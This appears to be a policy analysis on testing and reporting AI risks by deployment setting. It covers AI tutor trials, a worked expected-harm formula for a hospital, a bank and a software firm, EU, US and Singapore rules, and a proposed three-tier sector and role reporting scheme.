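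The university result is harder to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors access to the assistant for their classes. Grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in classes with access than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimate was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

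Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused this, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If the whole effect came through those students, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a typical student almost to the bottom of the class. Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, perhaps by changing how their instructors taught, or something else caused much of the difference. At the end of the term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them.

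The three trials don't prove that the same technology helps in one setting and harms in another, because the tools, the students and the outcomes all differed. A trial that put one AI tutor into several school systems and gave every student the same test would be much better evidence.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the value of local design. Li and colleagues let instructors in 55 science and technology classes design their own AI tools, such as coaches that question students or simulated clients to interview. They randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 SD at the class level. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students, and contrast this with tools imposed by a central office. But the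 instructors in Maryland could also choose the assistant's materials and mode, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The instructors in Li and colleagues' trial also had regular workshops and technical help, and the trial was too small to tell which designs worked.

The Maryland trial is still a good example of a deployer testing an AI tool before releasing it widely. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the university's provost asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. She also co-wrote the resulting paper, even though its result was unfavorable to the university's own product.

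### One model in three settings

The formula for expected harm (the rate of faults, times exposure, reliance and severity) shows how much the setting can matter. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a software company use the same language model, and 2% of its outputs are faulty in each. The hospital's chatbot tells patients how soon they need care. The bank's staff use the model to summarise loan applications, and the software company's engineers use it to write code. All the figures are invented. Severity is in dollars so that the three settings can be compared, although putting a dollar value on a delayed diagnosis is itself a judgement.

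| | Hospital | Bank | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of faulty outputs | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Exposure (outputs a year) | 50,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Reliance (faults acted on) | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Harmful events a year | 400 | 40 | 400 |
| Severity of each | $20,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| **Expected harm a year** | **$8,000,000** | **$200,000** | **$200,000** |
| With a better model (rate falls to 1%) | $4,000,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
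| With a better deployment (reliance falls) | $1,600,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |

The hospital and the software company have the same number of harmful events, but the hospital's do 40 times as much damage. The bank and the software company have the same expected harm, but for different reasons.

The last row assumes that each organisation improves its checks. The hospital has a nurse phone every patient whom the chatbot tells to stay at home, and reliance falls from 40% to 8%. The software company runs automatic tests on all new code, which reduces reliance from 5% to 1%. The bank's staff already read the applications carefully, so a second reader reduces reliance only from 10% to 8%. Because the factors multiply, the change with the larger proportional cut does more good. Better checks therefore do more good than a better model in the hospital and the software company, but less in the bank.

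A better model can even increase harm if people trust it more. Suppose the bank gets the improved model, and its staff begin to skim the applications because the summaries are nearly always right. If reliance grows from 10% to 25%, expected harm rises from $200,000 to $250,000 a year, even though the model makes half as many mistakes. The developer's test would show an improvement, so only the bank could discover the problem.

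On the other hand, a better model helps every deployer at once, while each deployer has to improve its own checks. If 100 identical hospitals use the chatbot, halving its fault rate saves them a total of $400 million a year. Hiring the nurses saves each hospital $6.4 million a year, so at least 63 hospitals would have to hire them to save more than the better model does.

### Rules that grade AI by its use

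Several regulators already set requirements by use. Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses in Annex III or is part of a product already covered by certain EU safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the list does not cover whole sectors. For instance, a university's software for choosing applicants is high-risk but its software for booking lecture rooms is not, a distinction too fine for an industry list like SASB's.

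The Digital Omnibus delayed these requirements, however. It moved the date for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the same new dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The skin cancer model, as a medical device, would probably come under the 2028 date. The Act's duties for developers of the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, so the EU has put its tests of models into effect well before its rules for sensitive uses.

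American bank regulators have long required something similar, called model risk management. Banks keep an inventory of the models they use, have someone check that each one works, and monitor it afterwards. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 version on 17 April 2026, and two other agencies, including the OCC, issued the same text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the approach as risk-based, while the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) calls it materiality-based. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

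But the new guidance does not apply to generative AI or AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It covers a conventional statistical model that predicts which borrowers will default, but not a chatbot that summarises the same borrowers' applications, even if the loan officer reads nothing else. The banking sector has 15 years of experience in testing models where it uses them, but for now its guidance leaves out general-purpose models. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, so they may fill this gap.

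In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks and insurers, proposed AI guidelines under which a bank would judge the materiality of each use by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. Impact and reliance are close to the formula's terms for severity and reliance. Complexity isn't in the formula, but it affects how far anyone can trust the other figures, because a bank will struggle to estimate the fault rate of a model whose workings it can't inspect. Under this approach, the same model could be material when it helps to approve loans and immaterial when it drafts invitations to staff events.

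### Uses that nobody planned

A rule for deployers works only when an organization, such as a hospital, deploys the AI. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. Many of them were probably using a general-purpose chatbot at home with no hospital involved, so a standard for hospitals would not cover that use.

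CARE-Bench describes a failure in which someone mentions a vague symptom and the chatbot replies with self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions all at once. Each part may be medically sound, but the person still can't tell whether to go to hospital, go to bed or answer the questions. A test that graded each statement for accuracy would miss this fault. Only the developer is in a position to run a better test, so testing in the setting of use sometimes falls to the developer.

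Users can surprise deployers too, but deployers are well placed to notice. The University of Maryland offered its assistant as a study aid, but about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Neither a developer nor the university could have measured this in advance, and the university learned it from a semester of records. A test before launch would have to include a trial with real users, and somebody would have to keep monitoring use afterward.

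### Repeating the same test

If every deployer tests for itself, they will repeat much of each other's work. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each spend $50,000 testing the skin cancer model, for a total of $50 million. Perhaps $40,000 of each budget goes on collecting photographs with confirmed diagnoses and checking the model's answers against those diagnoses. If one body did that part for everyone, and each hospital spent only the remaining $10,000 testing the model with its own cameras, staff and patients, the total would be about $10 million.

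Sharing would also produce better results, since many hospitals have too few patients to learn much alone. Suppose a clinic photographs 200 patients with darker skin in a year, and four have cancer. The model's miss rate would be 25% if it missed one and zero if it missed none, but four cases are too few for either figure to mean much. A hundred such clinics would have 400 cancers between them, enough to detect a serious difference. So it often makes little sense to measure the rate of faults locally, even when it varies from place to place. Reliance is easier to measure locally, because a clinic can slip known errors into a practice session and find out within a few weeks whether its doctors catch the model's mistakes.

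Tests of AI in use also go out of date quickly. The model in the Sierra Leone trial changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro with about three weeks left, because Google updated it for everyone. Google and Fab AI deliberately kept the trial short and let the model change, as it would in any classroom. That makes the result more realistic, but nobody can say which version produced the gain. Mahdi's comparison with medicines is weakest here, because a drug stays the same after its trial. A standard would have to specify which updates require a new test, because a school that had to repeat an eight-week trial after every update might never finish.

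### Deployers without the expertise

The University of Maryland could study its assistant properly because it employs researchers specialising in education data. A village school or a small clinic has nobody like that. In Li and colleagues' study, the instructors knew their students, but the research team designed the trial, chose the statistics and ran the workshops. Knowing a setting and knowing how to measure something in it are different skills, and the case for deployment-specific testing tends to assume that the deployer has both.

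Smaller banks mostly fall outside the American guidance unless they use many models or complex ones, and Raman and colleagues want rules that don't overburden companies with few resources. Such exemptions save money, but they don't make a small clinic's patients any safer. If the clinic's doctors have no specialist to ask, they may rely on the model more than doctors at a large hospital do.

Deployers may also prefer not to find out that a system performs badly. A hospital that has bought a chatbot, trained its staff and announced the project publicly has a reason to design an easy test. Developers have the same conflict of interest, but regulators have far fewer of them to watch.

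### Risks that belong to no sector

Hospitals and banks have no reason to test whether their chatbots could help someone make a virus more contagious. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that making the virus requires a laboratory, so society should put its defences there. That argument was more persuasive when models mainly produced text. A model that can use tools and run programs can carry out some of the steps itself, at least in a cyberattack.

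Narayanan and Kapoor also propose some testing of models themselves. They wanted red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make an AI system do harm, to give early warning of what attackers could soon do. They thought outsiders should lead it, because a developer that finds its model useful for hacking might have to admit to releasing the model anyway. This kind of test examines what a model makes possible in any setting, and no deployer would have a reason to pay for it.

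Other risks appear only when many organisations use the same model. Suppose three banks use separate models to assess loans, and each model wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, all three banks turn down about one good applicant in 8,000. If the banks use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at each, all three turn down one in 20. In both cases, a bank that tested its own system would find an error rate of 5%.

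## Combining a common core with sector and role requirements

Combining a common core with sector and role requirements is meant to catch problems that companies miss when they test only their own systems. A bank that does this will not find out that its competitors' systems make the same mistakes, and the developer of a medical model will not find out that doctors have stopped checking the results.

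In *AI-Related Risk* (2023), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava made an early, preliminary proposal to combine general AI disclosures, which give readers context, with industry-specific ones. They had looked for AI risks that the SASB Standards miss, and concluded that these may differ by industry and by a company's place in the AI value chain. A company that trains a model may therefore have different things to report from one that buys it, even if both are in health care.

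Witzel and Bhargava considered only financial materiality, so the hospital's late diagnoses would be material only if they threatened its finances. Both were connected with NuEnergy.ai, which sells software for measuring trust in AI and could gain from stricter reporting.

### Three tiers for a bank

In October 2026, Saeri and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme for large companies. All of them would report on a few risks that affect most companies, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Each company would then add the risks its sector is vulnerable to and those its role makes it responsible for. In their example, a bank would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks because every large company would, on fraud because finance is vulnerable to it, and on multi-agent risks because the bank deploys AI. Multi-agent risks come from AI systems interacting, for instance when one system's failure spreads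 to others. The bank could acknowledge all three risks without describing its defences.

Saeri and colleagues suggest deciding which risks belong to which sector and role by starting from the five-point ratings in their survey of AI risk experts. They labelled a median rating of 5 for a sector "extreme" and a mean rating of about 4.5 or more for a role "primary". But the proposal does not set a cut-off, and the choice makes a big difference.

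With a cut-off of "extreme" for sectors and "primary" for roles, the bank would have to report on 17 of the 23 risks with usable ratings. All 17 come from the sector tier. The role tier adds nothing because deployers have primary responsibility for only two risks, multi-agent risks (4.7) and environmental harm (4.6), and finance is extremely vulnerable to both. The core adds nothing either, because finance is also extremely vulnerable to cyberattacks. If the sector cut-off fell from 5 to 4, the bank would have to report on all 23.

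The table compares the bank with a retailer. It assumes that both deploy AI but do not develop it, and that the core contains only the survey's category of weapons and cyberattacks.

| Sector cut-off | Role cut-off | Risks for the bank | Risks for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 17 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 23 | 12 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 21 | 18 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 23 | 23 |

The scheme becomes uniform in the bottom row because the experts gave deployers a mean score of at least 3.7 for every risk. Saeri and colleagues classed 96 of the 100 largest companies as deployers, so nearly all 100 would report on every risk.

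The top row has the opposite fault, because the retailer would report on cyberattacks, environmental harm and multi-agent risks, but not on security weaknesses in its own AI, which include doctored photographs. Those weaknesses scored 4 for its sector and 4.3 for deployers, just below both cut-offs. If the retailer had trained the image model itself, it would also count as a specialised developer and its list would grow to seven risks, including security weaknesses, even though fraudsters can exploit a bought model just as easily.

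Hospitals would have a similar problem. In the survey, Saeri and colleagues found a median of 4 for health care's vulnerability to discrimination, loss of privacy, and overreliance on AI. With a sector cut-off of 5, none of these three risks would be on a hospital's sector list.

Experts agree most about extreme cases, which is still an argument for a strict cut-off. When they rated how vulnerable users, developers and other groups were, they reached consensus on 81% of the "extreme" ratings but only 14% of the "moderate" ones. Consensus meant that more than 60% of answers matched the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. But some extreme ratings rest on few people. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the one risk to which experts rated manufacturers as extremely vulnerable.

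Another weakness of the role ratings is that Saeri and colleagues asked for a single score combining whether an organisation ought to act on a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how far it contributes to the harm. A hospital could score highly because it ought to protect its patients, even if only the developer can fix the model. A reporting rule based on that score might require the hospital to report facts it doesn't have. More research may not settle such cases, because experts' disagreements about responsibility are largely about who should bear it.

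### Partial versions already in use

Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Process framework combines a common core with separate questions for each role. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is built around the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD refined version 2.0 in a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) says it designed the simpler format particularly for small and medium-sized companies.

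The new version also covers AI agents and systemic risks, and in response to one question, organisations can describe settings where their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But it has no sector tier and still has no question about which risks an organisation faces.

The American standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with 72 types of practice that any organisation can use. Profiles adapt it to a particular sector, technology or use. Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025) does this for developers of general-purpose models. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes the 2025 version as the profile's first annual update, and Berkeley published another version in 2026, along with a profile for AI agents. These updates show that a small team can keep a profile current without revising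 the whole framework. But companies are free to ignore the profiles, and the framework mainly covers risk management, so two companies that follow it need not publish comparable results.

Partnership on AI chose to add an "AI dimension" to existing reporting standards. According to its July 2026 draft, none of the ESRS, the ISSB's standards, the SASB Standards or the GRI Standards has a topic on AI. A company that considers AI material can report on it separately or under an existing topic. The draft suggests questions such as where in the value chain the risks are concentrated, which of them only a supplier or customer can reduce, and how the company adapts its metrics to the settings where it uses AI. This approach takes little extra work because companies already publish these reports. But the draft adds no requirements and leaves companies to choose their own metrics, because AI metrics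 are still at an early stage.

| | Common to everyone | Tailored to sector | Tailored to role | Who selects the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' tiers | a few widespread risks | yes | yes | mainly the standard-setter |
| Hiroshima framework 2.0 | 11 actions | no | yes | the company |
| NIST's framework | 72 types of practice | optional profiles | optional profiles | the company |
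| Partnership on AI's draft | four headings | suggested questions | suggested questions | the company |

### How a developer can pass on what it knows

Whichever design a standard-setter chooses, the hospital needs information from the developer. The car industry has a method for passing on such information. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part before it knows which car the part will go into. The standard calls this a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the rest of the car and designs the part to be safe if those assumptions are true. The carmaker then checks them against its own design. If one is false, the carmaker has to change the car or get the part changed, and show that the combination is safe.

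Suppose a supplier makes a brake-control chip and assumes that a backup will take over within 50 milliseconds if the chip fails. A carmaker whose backup takes 200 milliseconds cannot use the chip as it is, even though it has no fault. Neither company could have found the problem alone, because the supplier had not seen the car and the carmaker did not know what the supplier had assumed.

The developer of the skin cancer model could state its assumptions in the same way. This table uses invented figures, including the earlier error rates of 1% on lighter skin and 6% on darker skin:

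| What the developer assumed | What the hospital finds |
|---|---|
| Staff take photographs with a clinical camera | They do |
| A fifth of patients have darker skin, so the model errs on 2% of images | Half do, so it errs on 3.5% |
| Doctors act on 25% of the faulty results | Doctors act on 50% in a practice session |

With 10,000 photographs a year, the developer would expect 50 harmful events and the hospital should expect 175. The hospital can work this out only because the developer published a separate error rate for each group. An overall rate of 2% would have hidden the problem. The hospital could now ask the developer for a better model, have a second doctor check the results, or stop using the model for some patients.

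The method suits the skin cancer model better than a general-purpose chatbot. A brake chip has a known function, so its supplier can list the conditions that matter. A chatbot's developer would have to make assumptions about tax advice, homework and thousands of other uses. It could make those assumptions for the common uses and tell customers they need to test any others themselves.

AI faults can also differ from the malfunctions that the car standard ISO 26262 covers. A model that misreads darker skin may do so because of how it was trained, without malfunctioning. A separate car standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that cause danger without malfunctioning, as when a camera-based system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. An AI standard would need to cover both malfunctions and dangers that arise without them.

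### What the EU requires developers to pass on

The EU AI Act has a looser version of this exchange. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that plan to build AI systems on them. The documentation must help those companies understand what the model can and cannot do, and meet their own duties under the Act. It must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into, its acceptable use policy, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

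That minimum does not specifically include error rates for different groups of people or a list of assumptions for the customer to check. A developer could meet it and still leave the hospital's software supplier unable to calculate how often the model will be wrong on the hospital's patients. Developers that release their models under free and open licences are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

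For a high-risk system, the hospital should get more information from the company that sells it the finished product. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could make it dangerous, the human oversight it needs and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The hospital must follow the instructions and monitor the system. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. This is fairly close to the carmaker's check, but these duties would probably not apply to the skin cancer model until August 2028. The seller also can't pass on an error rate that the model's developer never measured.

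This information is unlikely to reach the hospital through sustainability reports. Partnership on AI considers ESRS sustainability statements of limited use to business customers, but treats documents about individual models and systems as a main source for them. Investors, by contrast, rely mainly on financial and sustainability reports. A combined standard therefore has to specify who reports each fact and in which document.

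### Three scopes and double counting

If several companies contribute to the same harm, a standard must also specify which of them reports it. Saeri and colleagues point to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used method of accounting for companies' emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that a company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam that it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers' activities and customers' use of the company's products.

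Suppose a power station emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide to supply a data centre, which uses all the electricity to run an AI service for one hospital. The power station reports the 100 tonnes under Scope 1, the data centre under Scope 2 and the hospital under Scope 3. Each report is correct, but adding them together would give 300 tonnes. The overlap is deliberate, because each organisation can reduce the emissions in a different way. The power station could change its fuel, the data centre could buy cleaner electricity, and the hospital could use the service less. Adding up only Scope 1 emissions gives the correct total.

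Researchers have already tried to apply this idea to AI. According to Witzel and Bhargava, Henrik Skaug Sætra published a protocol in 2022 that sorts AI's social and environmental effects into three scopes, based partly on where in the supply chain people experience them.

For the skin cancer model, the hospital could report its 50 harmful events as its own, while the software supplier and the model's developer reported them as harm from their customers' use. An insurer covering all three would count 150 events unless each report stated which were shared. Adding up only Scope 1, as is done for emissions, would work if the standard always assigned an event to the deployer, but that assignment is just a convention. The carbon dioxide clearly comes from the power station, whereas a late diagnosis needs both a wrong result from the model and a doctor who trusts it. Preventing either would have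 prevented all 50 events, so it makes little sense to say that the developer caused 30 and the hospital caused 20.

The convention could also make developers look safer than they are. If readers looked only at direct harm, the hospital would have 50 events and the developer none. A standard would also have to require developers to report harm from customers' use of their systems, and require customers to tell them about it. This may be the hardest information to collect, because a hospital gains little by telling its supplier about its own mistakes.

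### Who decides what goes in the core

The three-tier scheme also leaves open who should choose the core. Saeri and colleagues give AI-enabled cyber threats as an example of a core risk because many companies are exposed to them. By that criterion, their own ratings support environmental harm more strongly. The experts considered finance, information, trade and manufacturing all extremely vulnerable to environmental harm, but manufacturing only moderately vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks. But they put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 at 50% for weapons and cyberattacks and 40% for environmental harm. A standard-setter concerned mainly with how many companies a risk affects might therefore choose a different core from one concerned with the worst outcomes.

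A reporting standard also needs a different core from an evaluation standard. A soft drinks company can reasonably report that criminals might use AI to attack its computers, but it has no reason to test whether a model can write malware. The model's developer should run that test. If a standard-setter used one core for both, it would either require the soft drinks company to run pointless tests or allow the developer to describe the risk of cyberattacks without testing its model.

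Keeping the core small may be difficult. Campaigners, regulators and investors can each make a good case for adding a topic, and no company gains much by opposing one extra item. A limit on the number of core topics would make people argue about which risks matter most. The standard-setter would also have to drop an old danger to add a newly discovered one, which could be unwise if both were serious. It could exempt emergency additions from the limit.

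### Who keeps the sector lists current

The survey covers 336 combinations of 14 sectors and 24 risks, while SASB's classification has 2,002 possible combinations. Repeating the survey would therefore be much easier than revising the ISSB's industry standards. Saeri and colleagues took about nine months from the first round of questions to publication, so a survey every year or two seems feasible.

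Having fewer sectors, however, puts very different companies in the same one. The retailer shares a sector with transport companies and electricity suppliers, so it would get the same sector list as a company that runs a power grid. Some risks could be on that list because of what an AI failure might do to the grid. Narrower sectors would help, but they would bring back some of the upkeep that has troubled the ISSB.

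The survey also doesn't provide metrics for companies to use. Even if experts agree that finance is vulnerable to fraud, one bank might report the money its customers lost and another the number of attempts it blocked. People who know the sector would have to write the metrics, and the surveyed experts may not know it well enough. About 69% of those who named their type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations. Participants needed experience or publications in AI risk to qualify, but not experience in the sectors they rated.

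Sector regulators could do some of this work. A bank regulator could maintain the metrics for finance and a health regulator those for hospitals, while one central body defined the risks for every sector. Banks and hospitals would then mean the same thing by "unequal performance", even if they measured it differently. The central body would still need the power to reject a regulator's list as too weak, since a regulator that works closely with an industry may be slow to add a topic the industry dislikes.

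### When nobody checks

A combined scheme divides responsibility among several organisations. Saeri and colleagues note that this can provide several layers of defence, but can also result in no one taking responsibility. Suppose a careful developer and a careful hospital would each miss 10% of serious faults, and their mistakes are independent. Then only 1% of faults get past both. But if each relaxes because it expects the other to find the faults, and each now misses 40%, then 16% get past both, which is more than the 10% that one careful organisation would miss alone.

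Written assumptions reduce this danger by making clear what each side is relying on, but they work only if someone has to act when an assumption turns out to be false. A rule could require the hospital to tell the developer what it found, and either retest the model or stop using it for the affected patients. The rule could also require the developer to warn other customers with similar patients. Without that warning, each hospital would have to discover the problem on its own, and some might miss it.

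An assumption can also become false after it has been checked. If the developer updates the model, the old error rates may no longer apply, and if the hospital buys new cameras, the old assumption about photographs may no longer hold. Each would need to tell the other about such changes. In the car industry, a new version of a part normally goes through a controlled process before carmakers install it, whereas an AI developer can change an online model overnight.

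Developers could also game the method by stating assumptions that hardly any customer meets. If a developer assumed that two specialists independently examine every photograph, almost any harm would count as the fault of a hospital that broke this condition. Partnership on AI suggests that companies disclose how their contracts divide liability along the value chain, which would help readers notice a developer that passes all the blame to its customers. A stronger rule would require the developer to show that a reasonable share of its customers meet its conditions.

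### Is it worth the cost?

Nobody has tried the full three-tier scheme, so its costs and benefits are uncertain, but a rough estimate of the savings is possible. If assessing and reporting one risk costs a company $20,000 a year, a uniform list of 23 risks would cost $460,000. With the strictest cut-offs in the earlier table, the bank would pay $340,000 for 17 risks and the retailer $60,000 for three. For 500 such banks and 500 such retailers, the scheme would save $260 million a year, about three-quarters of it for the retailers.

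So tailoring saves little in finance, where experts think nearly every risk is serious. It saves much more in sectors with short lists, provided the lists contain the right risks. The retailer's three-item list would leave out the weakness that causes false refunds, which cost it $540,000 a year in the earlier example. Adding that risk would cost another $20,000. The simplest correction is to treat the three tiers as a minimum and require a company to add any other risk that is material to it, as the ESRS already do for matters their topics don't cover. The retailer has a financial reason to notice its losses, but a hospital may not notice late diagnoses unless it is required to check for them.

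The extra reporting can be worthwhile even if it prevents little harm. If a harmful event costs $20,000, as in the earlier hospital example, reporting on a risk pays for itself by preventing one event a year. But the hospital would pay for the report while its patients got most of the benefit, so the hospital might oppose a rule whose total benefits exceeded its cost.

Saeri and colleagues propose the tiers only for large companies, so a small organisation such as a village clinic would publish nothing. That is sensible if the clinic has three doctors and no one who can analyse data. It would still have to decide whether to trust the skin cancer model with its own patients, relying on the error rates and assumptions the developer had passed on.
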